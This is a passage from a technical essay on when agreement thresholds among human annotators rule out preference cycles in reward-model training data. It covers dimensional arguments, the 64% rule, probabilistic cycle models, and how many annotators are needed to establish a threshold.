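| 10 | 90.9% | 5 | 91 | 12 |

The assumption helps most when there are many responses and few dimensions. Without it, a panel of five that ranks nine responses must be unanimous to rule out cycles. If the annotators differ in only three dimensions, four votes out of five are enough. With ten dimensions, the assumption does not lower the threshold for nine responses.

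There can be fewer dimensions than features. If annotators weigh ten features but differ only in the weights they give to two of them, their points lie in a plane, and Helly's theorem applies within that plane. The threshold is then 66.7% instead of 90.9%. The threshold is also lower if the responses vary in few ways, for example because longer ones are always more detailed and more formal by the same proportion. Crès and Ünver make a similar point about politics. François Mitterrand's 1981 platform contained 110 propositions, but if a candidate's position on every issue follows from one or two ideological dimensions, only those dimensions count.

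If every annotator wants more of some feature, such as accuracy, the number of dimensions falls by one. Doubling all of an annotator's weights changes none of their preferences, so only the ratios between weights matter. When every annotator gives accuracy a positive weight, dividing their other weights by their accuracy weight leaves d−1 numbers per annotator. The threshold for d features then falls from d/(d+1) to (d−1)/d.

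| Features that annotators weigh | Threshold in general | Threshold if everyone values one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 90% |

With two features, such as accuracy and brevity, a simple majority is therefore enough to rule out cycles as long as everyone values accuracy, even if some annotators like brevity and others like length. In the medicine example, annotators weigh caution, warmth and brevity, and they may all want more of each. Three such features allow cycles with up to two-thirds support, and the weakest majority in that example is 58%, which is below that limit.

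Personal ideals can raise the number instead. Suppose annotators have their own ideal length and ideal level of formality, and also differ in how much they care about each. If the penalty for missing an ideal is the weight times the squared distance, an annotator's total penalty is

w₁(x₁ − p₁)² + w₂(x₂ − p₂)²,

where x₁ and x₂ are the response's length and formality and p₁ and p₂ are the annotator's ideals. Multiplying this out shows that comparisons between responses depend on four personal numbers: w₁, w₂, w₁p₁ and w₂p₂. Dividing by w₁, which is positive for everyone, leaves three. Two features thus count as three dimensions, and a threshold of 75% is enough. If everyone cared about both features in the same proportion, the count would be two and the threshold 66.7%.

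A few annotators will probably not fit any such model. The calculation is the same as for annotators with cyclic preferences, but applied to the d+1 incompatible steps. If a share e of annotators have unrestricted views, the combined support for these steps is at most d + e, so the threshold has to rise to

(d + e)/(d + 1).

If 10% of annotators are exceptions, the threshold rises from 50% to 55% for one dimension, from 66.7% to 70% for two, and from 75% to 77.5% for three. Three exceptions among a thousand annotators are enough to violate Sen's condition, but they raise the threshold for one dimension only from 50% to 50.15%. If the exceptions are at least consistent, the threshold for m responses still cannot exceed (m−1)/m, so they do not raise it for three responses judged in two dimensions.

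## When is 64 per cent agreement enough?

With many dimensions, the threshold d/(d+1) is close to unanimity. Caplin and Nalebuff showed in 1988 that 64% agreement is enough to rule out cycles, whatever the number of dimensions or responses, if annotators have half-space preferences and their views are spread around a single peak rather than split into distant groups. In 1991, they relaxed the condition on views to allow more distributions, including the bell curve.

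This helps more when there are more responses to rank. With three responses, the threshold falls only from 66.7% to 64%. With nine, the number that some of OpenAI's contractors ranked, it falls from 89% to 64%, so a panel of ten needs seven votes instead of nine to decide between two responses.

### What counts as a single peak

Each annotator is again a point in space, representing either their personal weights or their ideal point. The density at a point measures how closely annotators cluster around it. The 1988 theorem requires a concave density, which means the density halfway between any two points is at least the average of the densities at those points. If these are 1 and 9, the density at the midpoint must be at least 5. The 1991 theorem also covers log-concave densities, for which the density at the midpoint only has to reach the geometric mean, here 3. Both theorems require the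 region containing the annotators to be convex.

A tent-shaped density is concave. A bell curve is log-concave but not concave, because its sides flatten out. A uniform density over a convex region is both. Neither condition allows two separate peaks, because the density would dip between them. Log-concavity also excludes heavy tails, because far from the peak the density must fall at least as fast as an exponential curve.

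### Why every retained pair agrees with the mean annotator

The mean annotator is a hypothetical person whose weights or ideal point are the average of everyone's. No real annotator needs to hold these views. The argument only requires the mean annotator's preferences to be consistent, and they are, because anyone who judges by weighted features or by distance has consistent preferences.

The main step of the proof is to show that any half-space containing the mean annotator also contains at least 1/e (about 36.8%) of the population. It is enough to consider half-spaces whose boundary passes through the mean, because any other half-space containing the mean contains one of these.

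Which side of the boundary an annotator is on depends only on their position along a line perpendicular to it, so the problem reduces to one dimension. Caplin and Nalebuff's 1991 proof relies on a theorem by András Prékopa and Christer Borell, which implies that a log-concave density stays log-concave after this reduction. The running total of that density from one end is also log-concave.

Put the mean at 0, let G(x) be the share of annotators at or below x, and write g for G(0), the share on the lower side of the mean. The logarithm of G is concave, so its graph never rises above its tangent at 0. If c is the slope of that tangent, then

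G(x) ≤ g × e^(cx).

Because 0 is the mean, the total distance of the annotators below it equals the total distance of those above it. Per annotator, the first total is the area under G to the left of 0, and the second is the area between G and 1 to the right of 0. By the inequality, the left area is at most g/c. The right area is at least (ln(1/g) − 1 + g)/c, which is the area above the curve g × e^(cx) up to the point where that curve reaches 1. Since the two areas are equal,

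g ≥ ln(1/g) − 1 + g.

Therefore ln(1/g) is at most 1, so g is at least 1/e. An exponential distribution reaches this limit. If most annotators care a little about caution and a long tail cares much more, up to 63.2% of annotators can lie below the mean.

If more than 63.2% of annotators prefer A to B, those who do not make up less than 36.8%, and their half-space is too small to contain the mean annotator. The mean annotator therefore prefers A to B, and the same reasoning applies to every other retained pair. Since all the retained pairs match the preferences of one consistent person, they cannot form a cycle. The 64% in the theorem's name is 63.2% rounded up.

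Greenberg's theorem guarantees that some alternative is unbeaten, but that alternative may not be on the list. Here, the listed response that the mean annotator likes best is unbeaten.

The argument also limits how many annotators can disagree with a ranking implied by the retained pairs. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, the mean annotator prefers A to D, so at most 63.2% of annotators can prefer D to A. Without the two conditions, all of them can. This happens when three equal groups rank the responses D > A > B > C, C > D > A > B and B > C > D > A, even though two-thirds of annotators support each step from A to D.

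### Lower thresholds for more regular spreads

Crès and Tvede, in *Production in Incomplete Markets*, restate the 1991 theorem as a formula that covers a whole family of densities. It applies if the density, raised to some positive power ν, is concave on a bounded convex region. A flat cut through the mean then never leaves more than a share r(d + 1/ν) on one side, where

r(a) = 1 − (a/(a+1))^a.

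Setting ν to 1 gives the concave case. As ν grows, the density approaches uniform and the limit approaches r(d) = 1 − (d/(d+1))^d. As ν shrinks towards zero, the limit rises to 63.2%, the figure for log-concave densities. In one dimension, half-space preferences make a simple majority sufficient for any spread, so the formula is not needed.

| Dimensions | Any spread | Log-concave | Concave | Uniform |
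|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 63.2% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 63.2% | 59.0% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 63.2% | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 63.2% | 63.0% | 63.0% |

The uniform column comes from an inequality by the geometer Branko Grünbaum. Meyer, Nazarov and colleagues (2017) note in *Generalized Grünbaum Inequality* that cones are among the shapes that reach its limit. In two dimensions, a cone is a triangle. A line through a triangle's centre of mass, parallel to one side, cuts off a smaller triangle with two-thirds of the height and so four-ninths of the area. The other five-ninths, or 55.6%, is on the other side of the line.

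A small example shows that cycles can have exactly this much support. Suppose each annotator divides a total weight of 1 among caution, warmth and brevity, and the annotators are spread evenly over the triangle of possible divisions. Response A scores 3 on every feature. Response B scores 5 on caution and 2 on each of the others. Response C scores 4 on caution, 4 on warmth and 1 on brevity.

Everyone gives A a total of 3. B's total is 2 plus three times the weight on caution, so A beats B among annotators who put less than a third of their weight on caution. Likewise, B beats C among those who put less than a third on warmth, and C beats A among those who put less than a third on brevity. Each group makes up five-ninths of the population, so every step of the cycle has 55.6% support. A 55% threshold therefore keeps the cycle, while a 56% threshold removes it.

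With seven features and seven responses, the same construction gives a cycle with 60.3% support at every step, so a 60% threshold is too low even for a perfectly even spread. The support approaches 63.2% as the number of features grows, so no threshold below 63.2% rules out cycles for every number of dimensions.

### Symmetric spreads need only a simple majority

A distribution is symmetric about its centre if every group of annotators has an equally large mirror image on the opposite side. A half-space that excludes the centre does not overlap its mirror image, which holds the same share of annotators, so it can hold at most half of them. Any half-space that holds a majority therefore contains the centre, and simple majority rule produces no cycles. Normal distributions are symmetric in this sense, even if opinion varies more in some directions than in others.

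Voters can be symmetrically distributed without a single peak. Four equal factions at the corners of a square are one example, and a simple majority is enough for them too. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) shows that a point is unbeaten by every possible alternative under simple majority rule only if, for any range of directions, exactly as many voters want to move away from it in those directions as in the opposite ones. A slight imbalance breaks this condition, although a finite list of responses may not include one that beats the point.

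A threshold somewhat above 50% allows for such imbalances. How far above 50% it must be depends on half-space depth. *Data depth and floating body* (Nagy, Schütt and Werner, 2018) defines the depth of a point as the smallest share of the population in any half-space that contains it. The mean was useful in the proof above only because its depth is at least 36.8%, so the same reasoning works for other points. If some point has depth h, a threshold of 1 − h removes every cycle, because all retained pairs agree with a hypothetical annotator at that point.

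This puts the thresholds for half-space preferences on one scale. The centre of a symmetric distribution has a depth of at least 50%, which gives a threshold of 50%. In d dimensions, every population has a point with a depth of at least 1/(d+1), which gives a threshold of d/(d+1). A developer who knew where annotators stood could look for the deepest point and use the threshold it gives, without assuming the distribution has a particular shape.

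### Three factions

The same three responses produce a cycle that survives a 64% filter if the annotators form three equal, tight factions near the corners of the triangle instead of being evenly spread. One faction puts 80% of its weight on caution, one on warmth and one on brevity, and each splits the rest equally between the other two features. The caution faction disagrees only with A over B, the warmth faction only with B over C, and the brevity faction only with C over A, so each step of the cycle has two-thirds support.

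The preferences are still half-space preferences, so the spread of opinion causes the failure. The mean annotator gives each feature a third of the weight and therefore scores all three responses at 3 points. The mean annotator lies in the middle of the triangle, where there are no real annotators. The annotators who do not prefer A to B occupy a half-plane that contains the mean annotator but only one faction, or 33.3% of the population. If the spread were log-concave, that half-plane would contain at least 36.8%.

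The three factions do not have to include every annotator. If the rest cover the triangle evenly, support for each step of the cycle lies between 55.6% and 66.7%, and it exceeds 64% once the factions make up more than 76% of the population. In three dimensions, four equal factions can sustain a cycle up to the 75% limit.

Unequal factions make it harder for a cycle to pass a 64% filter. If at least 36% of annotators share one ranking, any group of more than 64% includes some of them, so every retained pair agrees with that ranking and no cycle can remain, however the other annotators rank the options. In the medicine example, 42% of the annotators share a ranking, so a 64% filter cannot keep a cycle. A cycle among three factions passes the filter only if each faction has less than 36% of the annotators. Factions of 35%, 33% and 32% could produce such a cycle, but with factions of 40%, 30%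 and 30% the weakest step has only 60% support, so the filter removes it.

A few annotators outside a log-concave majority also do limited damage. Suppose a share u of annotators have arbitrary views and the rest meet both conditions. A pair that the mean of the rest does not support can win over at most 63.2% of the rest and all of the exceptions. The threshold therefore has to rise to

63.2% + 36.8% × u.

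With 10% exceptions, this is 66.9%. The rounding from 63.2% to 64% covers about 2%.

Many small factions may be less likely to produce a cycle than three large ones. Crès and Ünver start from the worst case, in which voters stand at equally distant corners of a space with many dimensions, then let political platforms differ along only a few randomly chosen directions. As the number of voters grows, their positions along these directions approach a symmetric distribution, and the mean voter's ideal platform almost surely becomes unbeatable by simple majority. This result requires the directions to be random, so it does not rule out cycles when responses differ mainly in the respects that divide three large factions, such as caution, warmth and brevity in the example.

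All these guarantees describe a whole population, and a small panel can deviate from it. Three annotators drawn at random from a bell curve in two dimensions can hold the three rotated rankings and produce a cycle with two-thirds support. As with the earlier thresholds, the same population must also judge every pair. This condition fails in Crès and Tvede's model of shareholders who vote on a firm's plans. When shareholders expect a new plan to win, those who dislike it sell shares to those who like it, which gives the plan more votes. Two plans can then each defeat the other, even under rules that require near-unanimity. Annotators who choose which comparisons to judge could distort a dataset in a similar way.

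### Whose preferences does the filter keep?

If the two conditions hold, any majority that disagrees with the mean annotator is at most 63.2%, so a 64% filter drops every pair with such a majority. The filter does not reproduce the mean annotator's complete ranking, because many pairs fall below the threshold.

This is welcome partly because the mean annotator's ranking can coincide with the ranking by total benefit. When annotators score responses with personal weights, the sum of everyone's scores for a response is the number of annotators times the mean annotator's score, so the two rankings match. They also match if annotators have ideal points and their dissatisfaction grows with the squared distance from those points. A vote records which response a person prefers but not how strongly, yet under these assumptions 64% agreement is enough to show which response has the higher total. Crès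 and Tvede describe a similar advantage for firms. The economist Jacques Drèze argued in 1974 that a firm whose shareholders value its future income differently should use the average of their valuations, and Crès and Tvede find it remarkable that majority voting can support this choice.

The argument from total benefit requires weights that are comparable between people, which votes alone cannot establish. Suppose one annotator cares four times as much about brevity as about caution, and another has the opposite priorities. If both have a total weight of 1, the mean annotator cares equally about the two features. If both have a weight of 1 on caution, their weights on brevity are 4 and 0.25, and the mean annotator cares about twice as much about brevity. If both instead have a weight of 1 on brevity, the mean annotator cares about twice as much about caution. The votes are the same in all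 three cases. The guarantee against cycles requires only that one such scaling gives a log-concave spread, but the person whom the retained pairs represent depends on which scaling a developer considers fair.

Extreme views also affect the mean. In Nagy and colleagues' example of 47 stars plotted by temperature and brightness, four giant stars pull the average away from the main group, while the deepest point stays inside it. Log-concavity limits this pull by excluding heavy tails. Suppose instead that annotators differ only in the weight they give caution relative to brevity, and that this weight has a heavy tail, with a share 1/x² of annotators above x for every x ≥ 1. The mean weight is then 2, but 75% of annotators are below it. A pair can therefore pass a 64% filter even though the mean annotator prefers the other response. There is still no cycle, because the annotators differ in only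 one dimension.

Even in a regular population, few annotators may resemble the mean annotator. If opinion follows a bell curve in two dimensions, only the most central 6% of annotators are certain to agree with every pair that could pass a 64% threshold, rising to 30% for an 80% threshold. In ten dimensions, the share at 64% is roughly one annotator in 100 million, because almost everyone is far from the average in some respect. A real list of responses contains only a few of the possible pairs, so many more annotators will agree with all the retained ones.

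## How likely are cycles at thresholds below the guaranteed ones?

A guaranteed threshold must rule out cycles even for the worst set of views that its assumptions allow. If such views are rare, a developer could choose a lower threshold and accept a small risk of cycles. In models of random opinion with three responses and many annotators, cycles occur in 6% to 9% of cases under simple majority and in fewer than 0.1% at a 60% threshold. With more responses, cycles at such a threshold are even rarer, but mainly because hardly any pair of responses reaches that level of agreement.

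### When every ranking is equally likely

The standard model is the impartial culture, in which each annotator independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so three annotators can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A majority cycle occurs only when the annotators hold three different rankings that are rotations of one another. They can divide these rankings among themselves in six ways, and the cycle can run in either direction, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. The rate rises to 6.9% for five annotators and approaches 8.8% as the group grows, according to earlier results collected in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020).

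If the three majorities were independent coin flips, 25% of outcomes (two of eight) would be cycles. The actual rate is lower because each annotator's preferences are consistent. An annotator who prefers A to B has a two-thirds chance of preferring A to C, so a response that wins one comparison tends to win the other.

A higher threshold reduces the rate quickly. Any ranking of three responses agrees with one or two steps of a given cycle, and only the three rotated rankings agree with two. If a share s of annotators hold one of those three, the support for the three steps adds up to 1 + s. All three steps can therefore exceed the threshold q only if

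s > 3q − 1.

For A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A by simple majority, more than half of the annotators must hold one of the three rankings ABC, BCA or CAB. At a 60% threshold, more than 80% must hold one of them, and at two-thirds even all of the annotators would not be enough. Under the impartial culture, where each annotator is equally likely to hold any ranking, about half hold one of these three. With 100 annotators and a 60% threshold, a cycle requires at least 83 of them to do so, which has a probability of less than one in ten billion.

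But the filter also removes nearly all other verdicts. The expected support for every pair is 50%, so only 3.5% of pairs would get the required 61 votes out of 100 in either direction. With 1,000 annotators, fewer than one pair in a billion would pass. Under the impartial culture, any threshold above 50% therefore looks safe in a large group because almost no verdicts remain.

In small panels, lopsided votes often arise by chance, so a threshold can remove cycles without removing almost every pair. Suppose five annotators each rank five responses at random. Only requiring unanimity guarantees that there are no cycles. If four votes are enough, a cycle appears only when the annotators hold the five rotations of a single ranking, one each, which has a chance of one in 8.64 million. Lowering the threshold from five votes to four also raises the expected share of pairs that pass from 6.25% to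 37.5%.

### Cycles become almost certain in long lists

Under simple majority, cycles become more common as the number of responses grows. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other one by majority. With an odd number of annotators, there must be a cycle if no response is a Condorcet winner. Harrison-Trainor's figures for very large groups imply that there is no Condorcet winner in 17.5% of cases with four responses, 25.1% with five and 48.9% with ten. Cycles are more common than this, because they can also occur among the responses that a Condorcet winner beats.

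Liu and colleagues prove that, under the impartial culture with at least three annotators, the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as responses are added. For three annotators, their proof divides the m responses into separate groups of three. Each group has a 1/18 chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others, so the chance that no group does is

(17/18)^⌊m/3⌋,

where the exponent is the number of complete groups. The chance of a cycle is therefore at least 16% for nine responses and 85% for 100. These are low estimates, because the proof ignores cycles that involve responses from different groups. For eight responses it gives 11%, whereas Harrison-Trainor's figures imply at least 27%.

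The bound is far weaker for four annotators than for three. Four annotators cannot produce a majority cycle among three responses, so the proof uses groups of four responses, each with at least a 1/2,304 chance of containing a cycle. The bound reaches 50% only at nearly 6,400 responses, compared with 39 for three annotators. For five or more annotators, Liu and colleagues show that the chance of avoiding a cycle declines exponentially at some fixed rate as responses are added, but they do not calculate the rate.

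They extend the result to a Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight. An annotator chooses a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, removes it from the list, chooses the next in the same way, and so on. If the largest weight is at most R times the smallest, and the number of annotators n is three or at least five, the chance of a cycle is at least

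1 − exp(−(m − 2) / (3 × (6R²)^n)).

This bound still approaches 100% as m grows, but very slowly. If the best response has twice the weight of the worst, the bound reaches 50% at about 29,000 responses for three annotators and at more than 16 million for five. The true chance is higher, because for three annotators the proof counts only one of the 12 combinations that produce a cycle. Still, the theorem gives little information about lists of four to nine responses.

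The Luce model also shows that a panel can have cycles when the population it comes from has none. The chance that an annotator prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so a reward model could represent the population perfectly. The cycles come from sampling only a few people. If the weights all differ and the list of responses is fixed, the cycles disappear as annotators are added. Liu and colleagues instead fix the number of annotators and let the list grow, which adds more responses of nearly equal quality. Their conclusion that reward models cannot capture human preferences follows if the goal is to reproduce one panel's majorities, but not if the panel is meant to represent a larger population.

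Liu and colleagues also find that Condorcet winners become rare as m grows. Apart from logarithmic factors, the chance that one exists falls in proportion to 1/√m for three annotators and 1/m for any even number. All of these results concern simple majority and don't directly cover higher thresholds.

### When every division of opinion is equally likely

In a large population under the impartial culture, every ranking has almost exactly the same number of supporters. Balasko and Crès (1997), in *The Probability of Condorcet Cycles and Super-Majority Rules*, allow much more uneven populations. They describe a population by the share of people who hold each of the m! possible rankings, and treat every set of shares that adds up to 100% as equally likely. The chance of a cycle at threshold q is then at most

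m! × ((1 − q) / 0.4714)^(m!).

The expression in brackets is less than 1 only if q is above 52.9%. Above that, the huge exponent makes the bound fall towards zero as responses are added. Balasko and Crès conclude that cycles are rare at thresholds above 53%.

MacIver, in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*, objects that this bound is uninformative for short lists. At a threshold of 54%, it is 5.18 for three responses, 13.34 for four and 6.36 for five, and a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. MacIver therefore simulated short lists. About 6% of profiles with three responses had a cycle under simple majority, and roughly a quarter of those cycles survived at 54%. Reducing the rate to one in a thousand took a threshold of about 59% for three responses and 57% for four.

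An exact calculation for three responses confirms this. Diss and Pérez-Asurmendi, in *Consistent collective decisions under majorities based on difference of votes*, count the ways of dividing annotators among the six rankings that produce a cycle. For a large group and a threshold between 50% and two-thirds, their count gives a chance of

(4 − 6q)⁵ / 16.

The paper's corollary gives an exponent of three, but its derivation and table both require five. The six shares add up to 100%, so only five can vary independently, and the populations with a given cycle form a region in five-dimensional space. As the threshold rises, this region shrinks evenly towards the population in which three equal groups hold the three rotated rankings, so its volume falls with the fifth power of its edge length. At 60%, each edge is 40% as long as at simple majority, so the region has only about 1% of its original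 volume.

| Threshold | Chance of a cycle | Chance that the retained pairs are not transitive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.25% | 6.3% |
| 55% | 1.05% | 9.0% |
| 60% | 0.06% | 6.0% |
| 65% | 0.00006% | 3.2% |
| 66.7% | 0% | 2.5% |

A threshold of 55% eliminates most cycles, but it makes the retained pairs more likely to be intransitive than under simple majority, because the filter often drops a preference that two retained pairs imply. Diss and Pérez-Asurmendi find that transitivity is least likely at a margin of 7.4 percentage points, which corresponds to a threshold of 53.7%. This intransitivity doesn't matter to a developer who needs only acyclic data, but a 55% threshold doesn't help one who also wants every implied preference to pass the filter.

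In the same model, allowing annotators to rate responses as equal lowers the cycle rate under simple majority from 6.25% to 4.3%.

### Rare cycles or rare verdicts?

MacIver concludes that a 60% threshold is probably enough, but warns that no real population follows the uniform model. *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules* (Tovey, 1997) raises a more fundamental objection. As the list of responses grows, cycles become rare at every threshold above 50%, not just above 53%, but "for the disappointing reason that preferences are rare", meaning that the rule seldom ranks one response above another. At exactly 50%, the rule still gives verdicts, and the chance of a cycle approaches 100%.

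This happens because, in the model, support for A over B is the sum of the shares of half of all possible rankings. With three responses, that is the sum of three random shares out of six, which varies widely. With seven responses, it is the sum of 2,520 shares out of 5,040, so the random differences largely cancel out and support is almost always very close to 50%.

The model therefore also gives the chance that a pair passes the filter. The table compares the model with Balasko and Crès's bound at a threshold of 54%.

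| Responses | Upper bound on the chance of a cycle | Chance that a given pair passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | none (above 1) | 85% |
| 4 | none (above 1) | 70% |
| 5 | none (above 1) | 38% |
| 6 | 0.0016% | 3% |
| 7 | about 10⁻⁵⁰ | less than 0.00001% |

The bound becomes useful only when almost no pairs pass the filter. At MacIver's 60%, a pair passes in 63% of cases with three responses, 33% with four and 3% with five. The low cycle rate is thus a real advantage of the threshold for three or four responses, but for longer lists it mostly reflects an assumption that large groups are evenly split on almost everything. If a filter on real data keeps a large share of the pairs, the data do not fit that assumption, and the model's cycle rates for long lists do not apply.

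### How close is real opinion to random?

Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, prove that for three options and a very large sample, the cycle rate is at most 8.8%, the rate under the impartial culture, if the population's own majorities are transitive. A large sample reproduces every clear majority in the population, so when those majorities are transitive, the sample can have a cycle only if all three pairs are exactly tied in the population. Among populations with three exact ties, the impartial culture gives the highest cycle rate. Tsetlin and colleagues expect the impartial culture to be the worst case for more than three options too, but have not proved it.

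The ceiling does not apply to a sample of fixed size. In an example by Tsetlin and colleagues, slightly more than half of the population ranks the options A, B, C, and the rest divide equally between C, A, B and B, C, A. About 75% prefer A to B, about 75% prefer B to C, and a tiny majority prefers A to C. In a sample with an odd number of people, the majority prefers C to A almost half the time, which usually creates a cycle unless the sample is very small. An agreement threshold works well here because the majority preferring C to A is usually small. With 100 annotators, a 60% threshold reduces the cycle rate from nearly half to about 2%.

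The other exception is a population that already contains a cycle, which large samples will reproduce. List (2001) examines how easily such cycles arise in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, an appendix to a paper written with Robert Goodin. List uses a test by Nicholas Miller that cancels each ranking against its exact reverse. If ten people rank the options A, B, C and seven rank them C, B, A, three people with A, B, C remain. A majority cycle exists only if the remaining people hold all three rotations of one ranking and fewer than half of them hold any one rotation. In the medicine example, nobody holds the reverse of anyone else's ranking, so all 19 annotators remain, in groups of eight, six and five. No group reaches half, so there is a cycle.

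Under the impartial culture, rankings cancel out on average. A slight but systematic departure leaves a remainder, and its pattern decides the outcome in a large group. As the group grows, the chance of a cycle falls to zero if the remainder clearly fails Miller's test and rises to 100% if it passes. List considers the fall to zero more typical because failing any one of the test's several conditions is enough. The 8.8% rate gives a sense of the proportions, since chance tips a large sample from the impartial culture in a random direction, and 8.8% of those directions lead to a cycle.

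Majority cycles seem to be rare in elections. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries to reconstruct voters' rankings and found no robust case of a majority cycle at the top. The only such cycle in the raw data, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups. They suggest that a few ideological dimensions structure most voters' preferences.

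Rankings of responses to the same prompt may be closer to the random models than rankings of political parties are. If the responses all come from one language model, they may be about equally good, so many pairs will be near ties. Even so, in *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of judgments on AI-generated graphic design, the rate of cycles on each of nine criteria was no higher than the 21.1% that random rankings would produce.

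Cycles made of near ties are also the easiest for a threshold to rule out. A population that departs only slightly from the impartial culture may have a cycle, but all its majorities stay close to 50%, so a 55% threshold removes the cycle if there are enough annotators. A three-response cycle that passes a 60% threshold requires a much larger departure. Such a cycle is extremely unlikely in a large group under the random models, but those models leave out the shared values that could divide real annotators into three factions.

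## Can a handful of annotators show that the threshold has been met?

A handful of annotators usually can't show that the threshold has been met. If 60% of a population prefers response A to response B, three people drawn at random from it are unanimous 28% of the time, and 23% of those unanimous verdicts are for B. To be 95% confident that more than two-thirds of the population prefers A, a developer needs at least eight annotators if they all prefer A, and about 40 if 80% of them do.

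The guarantees against cycles apply when every member of one group judges every pair of responses to a prompt. In practice, usually only a few people judge each pair, and different people often judge different pairs. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes existing datasets as sparse, with about three annotators per item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 datasets with at least three labels per item and found only four in which the same annotators had labelled all the evaluated items.

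Five of the 20 record preferences between AI outputs, such as chatbot responses, images or videos. In one of these, different people judged different items. The other four do not identify the annotators. The theorems require the annotators to be the same only within each prompt, but nobody can check this without knowing who they were.

A fixed panel is still enough if the only aim is to remove cycles from its own verdicts. If five annotators compare each pair and a pair is kept only when at least four agree, three responses cannot form a cycle, even if the five are not typical of other people. Sampling error matters when the retained pairs are meant to represent more people than the panel.

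### What three or five votes can show

The table gives the chance that a small panel reaches a verdict in either direction, and the share of those verdicts that contradict the population's majority.

| True support for A | 3 of 3 agree | Wrong direction | At least 4 of 5 agree | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 23% | 42% | 21% |
| 70% | 37% | 7% | 56% | 6% |
| 80% | 52% | 1.5% | 74% | 0.9% |
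| 90% | 73% | 0.1% | 92% | less than 0.1% |

Small panels can misjudge, in either direction, whether a pair meets the threshold. A two-thirds filter should drop a pair with 60% true support, but a panel of five retains it 42% of the time. The filter should keep a pair with 80% true support, but a panel of three that must be unanimous drops it 48% of the time.

Support near 60% is realistic for some kinds of AI output. Omar and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. When annotators choose between two options and favour each equally often overall, alpha equals the average squared margin. They report an alpha of 0.12 for AI-generated images and for web pages, which is the value that would result if every pair had 67% support. Their alphas of 0.04 for videos and 0.01 for synthetic speech correspond to 60%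 and 55% support. Support for individual pairs can be well above or below these levels.

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) collected eight to ten ratings for each of 100 pairs of chatbot responses, once as text and once as audio. A single text rater picked the same winner as the full panel on 61% of prompts, where guessing would give about 50%. On average, it took about three raters to reach the panel's winner and stay with it as more were added. This comparison somewhat favors small groups, because their raters also belonged to the panel. It also covers only which response wins, so three raters may be enough to find the winner but too few to show whether its support is 55% or 85%.

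*Judging with Confidence* (2025) states that the share of n randomly drawn annotators who prefer A is an unbiased estimate of true support p, with variance p(1 − p)/n. When true support is two-thirds, the standard error is 27 percentage points with three annotators, 21 with five and 9 with 25. Halving the standard error takes four times as many annotators.

### Different people for different pairs

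Suppose three equal factions hold the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, so that each step of the cycle has exactly two-thirds support. If one panel of three judges all the pairs, a unanimous cycle is impossible. If a separate panel of three judges each pair, each panel is unanimous in the direction of the cycle with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27. All three are unanimous with probability

(8/27)³ ≈ 2.6%.

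So with separate panels, not even unanimity rules out a cycle.

Larger panels do not solve this problem if the threshold stays at two-thirds. In a very large panel, measured support is close to two-thirds but exceeds it about half the time. The chance that it exceeds two-thirds in all three separate panels approaches 12.5%. If one panel makes all the comparisons, the chance is zero at any panel size.

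Setting the threshold above the guaranteed one does make cycles less likely. If 80% of each panel must agree and a separate panel judges each pair, the chance that a given three-response cycle meets the threshold at every step is at most 9.8% with five annotators per pair, 2.7% with ten and 0.35% with 20. These figures are calculated directly for the worst case, in which true support is two-thirds at every step.

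Separate panels can also produce cycles that the population does not have. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. If a separate panel of three judges each pair, simple majorities form a cycle 23% of the time, almost as often as three coin flips would. Requiring unanimity reduces this to 0.4% but discards 72% of the pairs.

These calculations assume that every panel is a random draw from the same population. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that when different groups of raters worked on different batches, rater behaviour differed between batches, which increased the overall variance. For a dataset on toxic language, the ideal number of raters per item rose from nine to 20 when the statistical model took the batches into account.

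A developer can easily avoid the problem of separate panels by assigning annotators to prompts instead of pairs. If each annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, as OpenAI's contractors did, the same people judge every pair in any possible cycle. A panel of five still misjudges the population, but its retained pairs contain no cycle if the quota is high enough for the number of responses.

### How many annotators are enough?

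Suppose 80% of the annotators prefer A to B, and a developer wants to conclude that true support exceeds two-thirds. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on sampling error, states that measured support exceeds true support by t or more with probability at most

e^(−2nt²).

Here t is 13.3 percentage points, and the limit falls to 5% at 85 annotators. The inequality is conservative because it covers every level of support at once. An exact binomial calculation shows that 40 annotators are enough. If true support were only two-thirds, at least 32 of 40 annotators would prefer A 4.8% of the time, while at least 28 of 35 would do so 6.3% of the time.

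The next table applies the same exact test to other thresholds. It shows how many votes a developer needs to conclude, with 95% confidence, that true support exceeds each threshold.

| Threshold | Smallest panel that can show it, if unanimous | Votes needed out of 25 | Votes needed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 18 | 59 |
| 64% | 7 | 21 | 73 |
| 66.7% | 8 | 21 | 75 |
| 75% | 11 | 23 | 83 |
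| 90% | 29 | impossible | 96 |

A panel of three cannot even show that a majority of the population prefers A, because three annotators drawn from an evenly split population will all prefer A one time in eight.

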